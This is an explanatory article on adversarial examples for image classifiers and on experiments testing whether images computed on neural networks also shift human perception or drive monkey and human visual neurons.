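# Adversarial vulnerability in humans and the analogy to machine learning

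## What an adversarial example is and whose judgment defines the error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has computed or designed to make a system err. The idea comes from machine learning. In the standard illustration, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda led an image-recognition network to label the picture a gibbon. The pattern was weaker than the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can store, and people see no meaningful shape in it even in a magnified copy.

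Human perception and judgment also fail in systematic ways. Illusions mislead nearly everyone, and the same confidence trick works on one victim after another. Researchers disagree about whether these are the same kind of failure as the misclassified panda, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a mistake. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, gave a practical reason to find out. If the brain resists a class of attacks that defeats networks, engineers could look for the mechanism that protects it. If the brain fails too, engineers might do better to build systems that stay secure despite fallible components. Nobody can read out a living brain's connections and compute an attack on them, so a shortage of known human cases does not prove that there are none.

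### How an attack on a network works

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture, one for each colour at each pixel, and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, a quantity that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. An attacker uses the same mathematics but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label until some other label becomes the most probable. A targeted attack aims at one wrong label, y, by looking for a picture X′ that makes −log P(y | X′) as small as possible while staying close to the original X.

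The usual search method is projected gradient descent. For every pixel value, the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a slight change would help the attack. The attacker moves all the values one small step α in their respective directions, pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from where it started, and repeats. For the untargeted case, with δ for the accumulated change and L for the loss, one round is

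δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, +ε).

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), ten rounds are enough to make the altered pictures for training, with a step size α of 2/255 and a limit ε of 8/255 on the total change to each pixel value. Each change is tiny, but the attack works because thousands of them push the output the same way.

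The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and it must be stated with a norm and a pixel scale. For example, an attacker might change four grey pixels, with values between 0 and 255, by +3, −4, 0 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, √(9 + 16) = 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same changes measure 4/255 and 5/255. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, while changing one value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 norm of only 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows a faint haze over the whole picture but not a single bright dot, while an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 allows either.

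A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the target's parameters, which it needs to compute the gradient, and a black-box attack works without that knowledge. Some black-box attacks query the target repeatedly, and others rely on transfer, in which an adversarial example fools a system other than the one it was computed on. Transfer is common. Elsayed and colleagues list earlier findings of transfer between networks with different architectures and training data, and even from a network to a decision tree, which is a different kind of algorithm. Examples computed to fool five networks at once are more likely to fool a sixth. When the target is a person, researchers usually rely on transfer. They compute the image on a network, called the guide model, and then show it to people.

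Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested a standard network on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a widely used set of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. Accuracy fell from 92% on clean images to 39% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 6% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255.

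The main defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training procedure attacks the current network and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, which amounts to minimising the worst loss that any change within the budget can cause. The resulting "robustified" network takes far more computation to train and is usually somewhat less accurate on clean images. The same architecture, trained this way, classified 74% of clean images correctly and 28% of images attacked at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues, with a much larger network and 500 million training images, most of them synthetic, reached 94% on clean images and 74% under attack. They estimated from the trend across many training runs that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, however much computation was used.

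### How the brain recognises objects

The optic nerve carries signals from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head, where neurons respond to edges of a particular orientation at a particular place. The signals then pass through a chain of areas called the ventral stream, where neurons respond to progressively larger and more complex patterns. Neurons in the middle stages respond to corners and textures, and those in the last stage, the inferior temporal cortex (IT), respond to whole shapes and objects, largely regardless of their position or size. The first wave of activity reaches IT in roughly a tenth of a second. It supports what *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes as core object recognition, the fast and seemingly effortless sorting of things into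 everyday classes such as cat, car or house. An image classifier does a comparable job in a comparable series of stages, and activity in its deeper layers predicts some of the activity recorded in the visual areas of monkeys.

The resemblance between human vision and classifiers is limited. A classifier receives the whole picture at one resolution, but the eye resolves fine detail only in about the central five degrees of the visual field, so a fine pattern in peripheral vision cannot affect a person. The classifiers in most of these studies only pass signals forward, while the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones, as well as connections within each area. The eyes also keep moving to collect new samples. Experimenters can prevent much of this additional processing by showing a picture for a fraction of a second and following it with a mask, a meaningless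 pattern that interrupts further processing. Under these conditions, a person probably works more like a feedforward network than someone with unlimited viewing time does. Even so, Wichmann and Geirhos judge networks to be promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects.

### Features that predict the label and mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave an influential explanation of why faint patterns can change a network's classification so easily. They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robust if it stays positive on average after the worst change that the budget allows. They argue that many useful features are not robust. These features predict the label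 in ordinary photographs, but people cannot make them out, and a small perturbation reverses them. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a cat's ears over an invisible texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

In their central experiment, they took training photographs, chose a new label for each one, perturbed the photograph slightly until a standard network gave that label, and filed it under that label. The resulting collection looks mislabelled to a person, but a fresh network trained on it classified ordinary, unaltered test photographs with good accuracy. This is hard to explain unless the perturbations carried real information about the classes. In a companion experiment, they built a training set that kept only the features used by a network trained to resist attack. Standard training on that set produced a network with considerable resistance to attack.

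On this account, attacks transfer between networks because networks trained on similar photographs learn similar non-robust features. People who do not use those features should be immune to attacks that rely on them. Ilyas and colleagues concede that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of parameters and no feature of the data. A brain could also have such bugs, but there would be little reason to expect a pattern computed on a network to exploit them.

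### Four ways to decide that an answer is wrong

Ilyas and colleagues assume that when people and a network disagree, the people are right. Most of the field does the same. This assumption rarely matters when studying networks, but it matters a great deal when studying people, because if "wrong" means "different from what humans say", humans cannot have adversarial examples.

Elsayed and colleagues addressed this objection before reporting that computed images had changed time-limited observers' answers. They argue that an adversarial example must cause a mistake, but that the mistake need not be a disagreement with human judgment. Their illustration is deciding whether a number is prime, a task with an objectively correct answer, where one wants the machine to be right rather than to match a hurried person's guess. The definition also does not require the perturbation to be invisible, because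 any change that alters how someone classifies a picture has altered what that person perceives.

For a human target, the argument about visibility rules out only a perturbation that makes no difference to perception. A person who sees only the altered picture could still call it a dog without knowing that anyone had tampered with it. The literature uses "imperceptible" for both cases.

That still leaves open what makes an answer a mistake. At least four standards could settle this, and they conflict in hard cases. The table applies them to a cat picture altered until people call it a dog, to the number 91, which many people think is prime although it equals 7 × 13, and to a forged signature that a bank clerk accepts.

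| Standard of correctness | Cat picture that people call a dog | 91 taken for a prime | Forged signature that a clerk accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the unperturbed input | Mistake | No answer: one changed digit turns the prime 97 into 91 | No answer if the forger began with blank paper |
| Judgment of a person with unlimited time | Mistake only if a longer look brings back "cat" | Mistake | Mistake only if patient inspection exposes the forgery |
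| Verdict of other people | No mistake if most say "dog" | No mistake if most say "prime" | No mistake if other clerks accept it too |
| Fact independent of observers | Disputed | Mistake | Mistake |

Machine learning research mostly defines an error as a departure from the label of the unperturbed input. This standard is easy to apply and allows human judgments to count as errors, but it holds only while the change is too small to alter the class. Otherwise, if someone painted a dog over a picture of a cat, everyone who then saw a dog would be counted as wrong. Elsayed and colleagues adopted this standard and supported it with the judgments of people who could look as long as they liked and generally still named the original class.

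The second standard also has a drawback. It makes the unhurried observer infallible by definition, so it cannot count it as an error when an image deceives people permanently. Such images may be possible. In a supplement, Elsayed and colleagues show a photograph of a cat that already looked a little like a dog. After perturbation it looks like a dog even on long inspection, and even a perturbation limited to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale makes it look more like one. They chose this picture for illustration and did not use it in their experiment. They acknowledge that studies of people without a time limit will need a better way to establish what an image truly shows than having humans label it by eye.

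If other people's judgment defines the error, a judgment is wrong only when most people disagree with it. A clerk who accepts a forgery that most people would spot has made an error, but nearly all visual illusions would not count as errors, because most people share them. A standard based on facts independent of observers also covers shared errors. For example, whether a signature is genuine depends on who wrote it, even if no examiner can ever find out. This standard is weakest for altered photographs. The camera may have been pointed at a cat, but the altered picture no longer records any physical scene, and one can reasonably hold that what a picture shows depends on what viewers see in it.

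The standard for what counts as an error therefore depends on the case. The original label works for small changes to photographs, and independent facts work for arithmetic, forgery and fraud. Many decisions, such as a purchase made under pressure, have neither, which leaves the judgment the person would have made if well informed and free of pressure. This standard resembles the unlimited-time standard and also misses errors that no amount of reflection would correct.

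### When the true label changes and the network's answer does not

The original label can be wrong for a perturbed input, and experimenters can measure this. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) start from the broad definition of an adversarial example as any input made so that the classifier's answer differs from the true label. They define the true label as the answer of an oracle, and use people as a stand-in for it. Researchers usually use a narrower definition, in which they limit how much the attacker can change the input and assume that the true label stays the same. An ordinary adversarial example is then a sensitivity error, in which the network's answer changes even though the input's meaning does not. Tramèr and colleagues studied invariance errors, in which a small change turns one digit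 into another but the network still gives its original answer.

Any choice of budget allows one of two errors. If the budget is smaller than the distance to the nearest image of another class, the network can still react to harmless changes larger than the budget, and if it is larger than that distance, the network is trained to ignore a change that matters. A measure of distance that always agreed with human judgment would solve this problem, but it could also be used to label any picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so building it is as hard as the recognition task itself.

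To produce such images, the researchers took handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and, for each, searched for the closest digit of another class after small rotations and shifts. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty evaluators labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a very large ℓ∞ budget, the automated method succeeded on 37% of the images and the handmade changes on 88%.

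They then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change within 0.4 could move its answer away from the correct label. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the evaluators only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same, which is desirable only if the altered image still shows the same digit. Robustified networks in general did worse here than an undefended one. At a budget of 0.3, on the digits whose label people had changed, the undefended network matched people's answers in 33% of cases, and the network robustified at the same budget matched them in none.

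These are simple digits with very large alterations allowed, and Tramèr and colleagues chose them because in 2020 nobody could make networks strongly robust on anything harder. Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem in photographs. Their best network gave wrong answers on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images after AutoAttack had altered them by at most 8/255. Three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled those images and stated their confidence. The researchers called an image valid if two of the four labelled it correctly or one person did so with high confidence. By this fairly generous rule, 727 images were invalid. On about 280 of these (39%), most of the human raters confidently gave the same wrong answer as the network.

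If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set is about 90%, close to the ceiling predicted from the trend across training runs. The estimate is rough because all three raters belonged to the research team, nobody tested the assumption about the other images, and the photographs are tiny. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out, the 90% does not measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them.

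The roughly 280 deceptive images are all instances of the hard case of the cat and the dog. If the original labels are correct, people misclassified these images, which makes them adversarial examples for humans. But if the viewers' judgment is the standard, the attack turned them into pictures of something else, and the network was right. Bartoldson and colleagues took the second view and proposed removing all 727 images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 74% to 79%.

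The source was a robustified network for a reason. In a simplified mathematical model, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) shows that an attack on a standard classifier exploits features only weakly related to the true label, so the true label doesn't change. A robustified classifier no longer relies on those features, so an attacker who wants to change its answer has to alter the features that the true label depends on, which are the ones people use.

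### What people notice, and what they can no longer recognise

A budget is also supposed to keep tampering out of sight, but its size doesn't reliably predict whether people will notice the changes. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Participants mostly missed changes of 1/255, spotted a majority from 4/255 and caught over 80% at 8/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested a newer attack on models that handle both images and text. People told to look for perturbations flagged only 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. Procedure may explain part of the difference, since Redgrave and Czajka showed each participant five versions of the same bird, which makes comparison easy.

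Perturbations with the same budget can also differ greatly in visibility, depending on the attack. The 2026 study also mixed images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16, and had participants pick the half that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from the two least visible. Every image was perturbed, so these percentages show relative visibility, not detection rates. Adversarial patches, which confine the change to a small region, vary even more. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning picked out the patched image in 4.2% of pairs for a new method and in 94.5% for an older one.

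Some attacks set no limit on how much pixels can change, and recolour a wall or regenerate part of a scene. For these attacks, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgment to define both the correct label and how visible the change may be. The label that most people give must be the same before and after the change, the network's answer must differ from it, and average ratings of how modified the picture looks must stay within a set tolerance of those for real pictures. In tests with 346 participants, all six attacks studied failed the visibility requirement. The definition is careful for attacks on machines, but it makes an adversarial example for the typical person impossible, because it treats the majority's label as correct and so only someone who disagrees with the majority could be fooled.

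*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) sets a minimum on how much the attack must change the picture, instead of the usual maximum, and requires the network to keep its original label. On CIFAR-10, the changes reached an ℓ2 distance of about 16, nine times what a uniform shift of 8/255 produces, and the objects came to look like coloured noise. The network still gave the original label every time, with nearly full confidence. A second network, standing in for a human viewer, recognised 48.5% of the images, compared with about 15% under random noise of the same size, so the attack spares some of the structure that other systems use. The evidence from people is limited to a pilot with five participants, which supports a gap between human and network but cannot separate the effect of this attack from that of noise. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success.

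Tramèr's altered digits had a new correct label that the network missed, but Borji's images may have no correct label. If the original photograph's label counts as correct, the network is right every time and a person who answers "I cannot tell" is wrong.

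## Images computed on neural networks that change what people report

Testing whether images computed on a neural network also mislead people is difficult for two reasons. People with unlimited time to look at a photograph of a cat almost never call it a dog, so a weak influence on their vision does not show up in their answers. Any damage to a picture also makes it harder to recognise, so extra errors don't prove that the pattern computed on the network had a specific effect. Elsayed and colleagues addressed the first problem by showing the images very briefly and the second by including two control conditions.

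### Altered photographs seen for a fraction of a second

The researchers' guide model combined ten networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each network received the picture through a simulated retina, a layer that blurred it more towards the edges, so that the attack could not rely on detail a viewer's eye would lose. The experiment paired cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, and broccoli with cabbage. The researchers perturbed each photograph so that the networks would label it as the other class in its pair, with an ℓ∞ budget of 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. That is four times the common budget of 8, and people can see the changes, but the researchers judged that someone with enough time would still name the original class.

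Thirty-eight people sat in a dim room and saw one picture at a time for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast masks of 20 milliseconds each. They then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". People make mistakes under these conditions even on unaltered pictures, so a small influence can change some of their answers.

The first control used the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped pattern is as strong as the original and has nearly the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the picture. Flipped perturbations changed the output of two networks not used to compute the attack on fewer than 1.5% of images, while aligned perturbations fooled them between 57% and 89% of the time. If people also make more errors with the aligned pattern than with the flipped one, a general loss of image quality cannot explain the difference.

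The flipped control doesn't rule out the possibility that an aligned perturbation only hides the cat's features. It might obscure the cat's ears, for example, while the flipped version obscures only the carpet. The viewer would then have to guess, and half of the guesses would be "dog" even though nothing in the picture looked like a dog. The second control, which the researchers called the "false" condition, addresses this by making both answers wrong. For example, a viewer might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". Hiding parts of the aeroplane gives no reason to prefer either answer, so if people choose "dog" more than half the time, the perturbation must have added something dog-like. The perturbation budget in this condition was slightly larger, at 40.

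People chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs, and the bias was strongest for spiders and snakes. It was clear in quick answers but not statistically detectable in slow ones. When the correct answer was one of the options, 29 of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs did worse on altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 did worse on them than on flipped ones. The difference from the flipped control was highly significant for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. Averaged over the three pairs, the aligned perturbation raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points.

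That last figure comes from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The paper's first experiment is the one published in 2018, not a replication of it. The 38 participants and the group sizes of 35, 24 and 32 are the same, and the paper's data statement confirms the earlier publication. The two publications therefore count as one piece of evidence about brief exposures.

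The 2018 evidence that people with unlimited time resist these images was thin: the researchers' own inspection of the pictures and an email survey of 13 participants about one picture of a spider that hurried viewers had often taken for a snake. In a later study by Veerabadran and colleagues, 50 people did the cat-and-dog task without a time limit and got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. People with more time therefore usually answer correctly, but some of the effect remains. The researchers concede that part of the original effect may come from perturbations that hide the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

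This concession makes the "false" condition more important, because covering something up cannot explain why people prefer one wrong answer to another. But both answers available in that condition were wrong, so the perturbation only influenced which mistake people made, whereas an adversarial example has to cause the mistake. The argument that hurried people are susceptible to adversarial examples therefore needs both the additional errors produced by the aligned pictures and the evidence from the "false" pictures that such patterns push people toward the intended answer.

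### Unlimited viewing and much smaller changes

The new experiments in the 2023 paper dropped the limit on viewing time and used perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. People make few errors when naming a single picture altered this slightly, so Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to compare two. They showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for example of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. Because both versions clearly show the same omelette, the obvious content doesn't favor either answer, and even a faint influence of the perturbation can show up over many trials. Each experiment had nearly 400 online participants.

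| Experiment | The two versions shown | Shift above 50% towards the networks' answer | Remaining alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like for the networks, and the same cat made less so | 3 to 5 percentage points | One version may simply be sharper |
| 3 | An object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points | The aligned version looks more distorted |
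| 4 | An object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | The question is odd, and people may interpret it differently |

Experiment 4 is the most convincing of these. Some participants had to pick the more cat-like version of a picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others, and their choices changed with the question. If they had just preferred the sharper or less distorted version, they would have picked the same one both times. For Experiment 3, a separate test indicated that people were not choosing based on distortion.

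The effect grew with the perturbation budget but was still measurable at a budget of 2, where people's choices in Experiment 4 matched the perturbation on 52% of trials. The choices of a network that had not been used to compute the attack matched it on 85.3%. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in a later account of the work, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and that people still see the original object clearly. Nobody mistook an omelette for a cat, and the question of which omelette is more cat-like has no correct answer. These pictures are therefore not adversarial examples for people in the strict sense, but they do show that human vision registers patterns that look like noise and responds to them in the same direction as the networks.

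People's choices differed from 50%, which the simplest version of the account by Ilyas and colleagues does not explain. In that version, attacks exploit features that predict the label for a network but mean nothing to a person, so the choices should have stayed at 50%. Either people use these features slightly, or the perturbations also contain a little of what people normally rely on.

Veerabadran and colleagues explored the second possibility by comparing two kinds of guide model that differ in how much they rely on shape. A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture and builds larger patterns out of local ones. A self-attention network cuts the picture into patches and relates each patch to all the others, and it tends to rely more on shape and less on surface texture. The difference between these two models was modest. On a standard measure of reliance on shape, the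 self-attention model scored 46.9% and the convolutional one 41.7%. When each model's images appeared in separate trials, people followed the perturbation 52.5% and 51.5% of the time, respectively, which is not a reliable difference. The researchers then showed people both models' versions of the same photograph together, each perturbed towards the same class at a budget of 16. People preferred the self-attention version by 10 to 13 percentage points.

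The perturbations from the self-attention model also contained more edges, often along the contours of the object in the photograph. Elsayed and colleagues had informally noticed in 2018 that many of their perturbations seemed to break up or strengthen the outlines of objects. But the correlation between edge strength and people's preference across picture pairs was only 0.16, so edges explain a small part of the preference. The architecture seems to matter less than one might expect, since self-attention resembles the visual cortex less than convolution does, yet it produced the images that people found more convincing. The simulated retina, which the 2018 team had suspected was important, made no reliably strong difference either. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same statistical regularities in natural images.

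Both papers raise the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the face seem more trustworthy. Neither tested this, and judging trustworthiness is very different from judging whether an omelette looks like a cat. If the effect occurs at all outside a forced choice, a shift of two points would be negligible for one viewer but could matter across millions.

### Guessing what a machine would say

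In a different group of experiments, people tried to predict a network's mistakes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as a bagel or a pinwheel. When choosing between the network's label and a random one from the same set, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they saw all 48 labels at once, 88% of participants still agreed with the network more often than chance. Later experiments extended the finding to patterns resembling television static, altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and three-dimensional objects with misleading textures.

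*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed these data and found much weaker agreement than the percentages suggest. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person guessing at random matches the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone had counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, well above the 2% expected by chance, but none of the 335 participants in the two versions of the experiment matched it on even half. The agreement was also concentrated in a few pictures, such as one labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance.

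Dujmović and colleagues then changed the answer options. One picture contains a glowing orange curve, which a network labels "volcano" with over 99% confidence. "Volcano" is easy to guess when the other three options are random labels, but harder when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit a glowing orange curve. Over ten such pictures, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random labels to 28.5% with competing ones, where chance is 25%. The researchers picked the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5% isn't a natural rate of agreement either. The network, however, gave its answers with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, including the competing ones.

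The choice of pictures mattered as much. Agreement fell below chance when Dujmović and colleagues used other pictures that the network labelled just as confidently but that people had rated as the least typical of their class. On static-like images that the team generated, people performed at chance overall and no better on any single image. Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that if an attack is visible and transfers well between systems, people will tend to see a resemblance to its target. To test something close to this, Dujmović and colleagues selected images on which at least nine out of ten networks agreed. People again did well with random labels and slightly worse than chance with competing ones, so an attack that works on many networks does not necessarily work on people.

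Even perfect agreement in these tasks would not have shown that the images fooled anyone. Someone who correctly guesses that the machine read an altered 4 as a 7 has answered the question correctly and still sees a 4. The abstract patterns don't depict anything, so there is no true label for a viewer to miss. Zhou and Firestone similarly point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, a difference that a classifier can't express because it must choose from its list of labels. They also ran a version in which they asked people "What is this?", and agreement was again about 10%. This question is closer to a test of perception, but participants still had to pick one of the 48 labels, even though many would otherwise have called the image a pattern.

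### Perturbations computed on robustified networks

The earlier guide models were all ordinary networks, or mostly so, and their effects on people were small. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robustified networks as guides and obtained very large effects. They started with photographs from nine everyday classes, including dog, bird, fish and crab. Their guides were four versions of ResNet50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, they computed one perturbation that drove the guide away from the correct class without targeting another, and eight more that each drove it towards a different one of the other classes.

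The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards, and then chose among nine buttons without a time limit. The perturbations had ℓ2 norms of up to 30, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of norm 30 spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a picture would change each value by about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. According to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, random noise begins to impair recognition at a norm of roughly 30, and the median distance between two natural photographs is about 132. Gaziv and colleagues note on a demonstration page for the project that studies of attacks on networks typically use norms of 3 or below.

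At a budget of 30, perturbations from the network robustified at 3 moved about 90% of people's reports out of the original category, while those from the ordinary network had almost no effect. The 90% alone does not show much control over what people see, since someone who recognised nothing and guessed among nine buttons would also miss the original category 89% of the time. The targeted perturbations address this problem, as the "false" condition did in 2018. People chose the prescribed class about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

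As a comparison, Gaziv and colleagues blended each starting picture with a random photograph of the target class, within the same budget, and this had practically no effect. The changes computed with the guide model were evidently far more efficient than adding a faint crab to a picture of a dog. The method also worked on arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, for which people chose the target 55% of the time. When the starting image was pure noise, they chose it 70% of the time, although for some targets the results were not convincing as pictures. People had to press one of nine buttons and could not answer "none of these", so they may choose "crab" for an image that only vaguely suggests one.

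Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a surrogate, a second network with the same architecture and training as the first but a different random starting point. This made the comparison fair because perturbations computed on the first network had to transfer to both the surrogate and people. People needed a perturbation about twice as large as the surrogate did for the same amount of disruption. With ordinary networks, perturbations that disrupted the surrogate had almost no effect on people.

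The amount of robustification also mattered. The guide trained at 3 worked best, the one trained at 1 had much less influence on people, and the one trained at 10 was somewhat less efficient. This fits the argument that attacks on robustified classifiers have to alter the features people use. A drawback of this defence is that training a network to resist small attacks also makes it a better tool for changing what people see.

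### Fooled, or shown a different picture

Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as an error when it differs from the label of the starting photograph, and they put the word "errors" in quotation marks. By that standard, the attack deceived people very often. The alternative interpretation is that the attack turned, for example, a picture of a dog into a picture of a bird, so people who answered "bird" were correct.

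The viewing times favour the second description. Varying the exposure between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the disruption, whereas in the 2018 experiment people usually reported the original class after a longer look. But 800 milliseconds is still brief, and a test with unlimited viewing time would be more informative. It could also ask people whether they notice tampering and what they think the original showed. If they still answer "bird" after studying the picture for as long as they like, neither their judgment nor other people's gives a reason to call the quick answer a mistake.

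Most of these images are probably best described as pictures of something else, or as mixtures in which the new object dominates. One objection is that the perturbations are small, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, but the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues showed that pixel distance is a poor guide to content. Like any doctored photograph, these images still mislead anyone who relies on them as a record of what was in front of the camera.

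The experiment showed that some image changes of this size can change what people report, even though random noise of the same size hardly affects recognition. Researchers had tended to infer from the effect of noise that people are stable against every change of that size, but random noise samples typical directions of change, and an attacker needs only one unusual direction. Gaziv and colleagues call the shortcuts they found "wormholes" and leave open whether every photograph has one to every other class.

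No independent group seems to have repeated these experiments directly, and all seven researchers from the 2018 paper also worked on the 2023 study of paired images. The newest human experiment instead tests whether robustified networks place the boundaries between categories where people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four robustified ImageNet classifiers and searched for pictures that two of them confidently labelled differently. They varied the input of an image generator until one classifier's label was, for example, "lion" and the other's was "race car". This method kept the pictures recognisable enough for people to classify. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each of the 1,008 pictures.

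Each of the four classifiers predicted individual answers with an accuracy of 48.6% to 51.3%, while the majority verdict of other participants predicted them with about 86%. The classifiers' average had to be about 50% whatever people said, because participants chose between the opposite answers of two classifiers, so exactly one classifier was right each time. The result is still informative because none of the four did noticeably better than the others, even though people largely agreed among themselves. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robustified networks that were not used to make the pictures. They matched individual participants 67.3% of the time, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time.

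The large effects that Gaziv and colleagues found are compatible with this gap. A network that shares only some of people's visual features can be used to compute a change that affects them, even if it classifies many other pictures differently than they do. The two studies also used different networks. Reznik and colleagues tested classifiers trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and Gaziv and colleagues had found that these classifiers steer people's answers significantly less well than those trained against ℓ2 perturbations. The gap may therefore be smaller for the networks that are best at changing what people report.

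## Images computed to drive individual neurons

People's reports are an indirect measure of how an image affects the visual system. Electrodes in a monkey's visual cortex measure the effect more directly, and researchers can also fit the guide model to the recordings. This brings the attack closer to a white-box attack than the experiments on people were, since their guide models used no brain measurements. But no firing rate is the correct one for a picture of a dog, so an image that makes a neuron fire very rapidly has not necessarily caused a mistake.

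### The closed loop

Most of these experiments follow the same loop. A monkey keeps its eyes on a dot while photographs flash up for about a tenth of a second each, and implanted electrodes count the spikes, the electrical impulses that neurons fire. One electrode often picks up several neighbouring neurons, so researchers speak of recording "sites". They then take a network already trained to classify images and fit a weighted sum of the activations in one of its layers to the recorded responses. If φ(x) is the list of activations for picture x and w the fitted weights, the predicted response of a site is

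r̂(x) = w · φ(x).

The researchers search for new images by following the gradient, as in an attack on a classifier, but they increase the neuron's predicted firing rate instead of the classifier's loss. Then they show these images to the same monkey, often the next day, and compare the recorded responses with the predicted ones. Some teams add the new recordings to the data, refit the model and repeat the search.

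In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used this method on V4, an area in the middle of the ventral stream. Their computed images made chosen sites fire more strongly than natural pictures do. In a harder test, they tried to drive one site strongly while keeping the other recorded sites quiet, and the computed images came closer to that pattern than hundreds of naturalistic ones did.

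Also in 2019, Ponce and colleagues published a method that needs no model of the neuron. An image generator turns a list of numbers into a picture, and a search uses the neuron's measured response to find numbers that increase it. This makes the method a black-box attack by repeated queries. *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"* (John, 2026) describes a follow-up by Wang and Ponce that runs two generators in parallel. The search works well when a neuron's response rises steadily along some direction in the generator's space of possible pictures, and badly when it rises and falls irregularly.

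Researchers have driven regions of the human brain in a similar way, although they measured the responses only with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In 12 new participants, images generated to activate particular visual regions did so more selectively than natural images, according to an abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2*.

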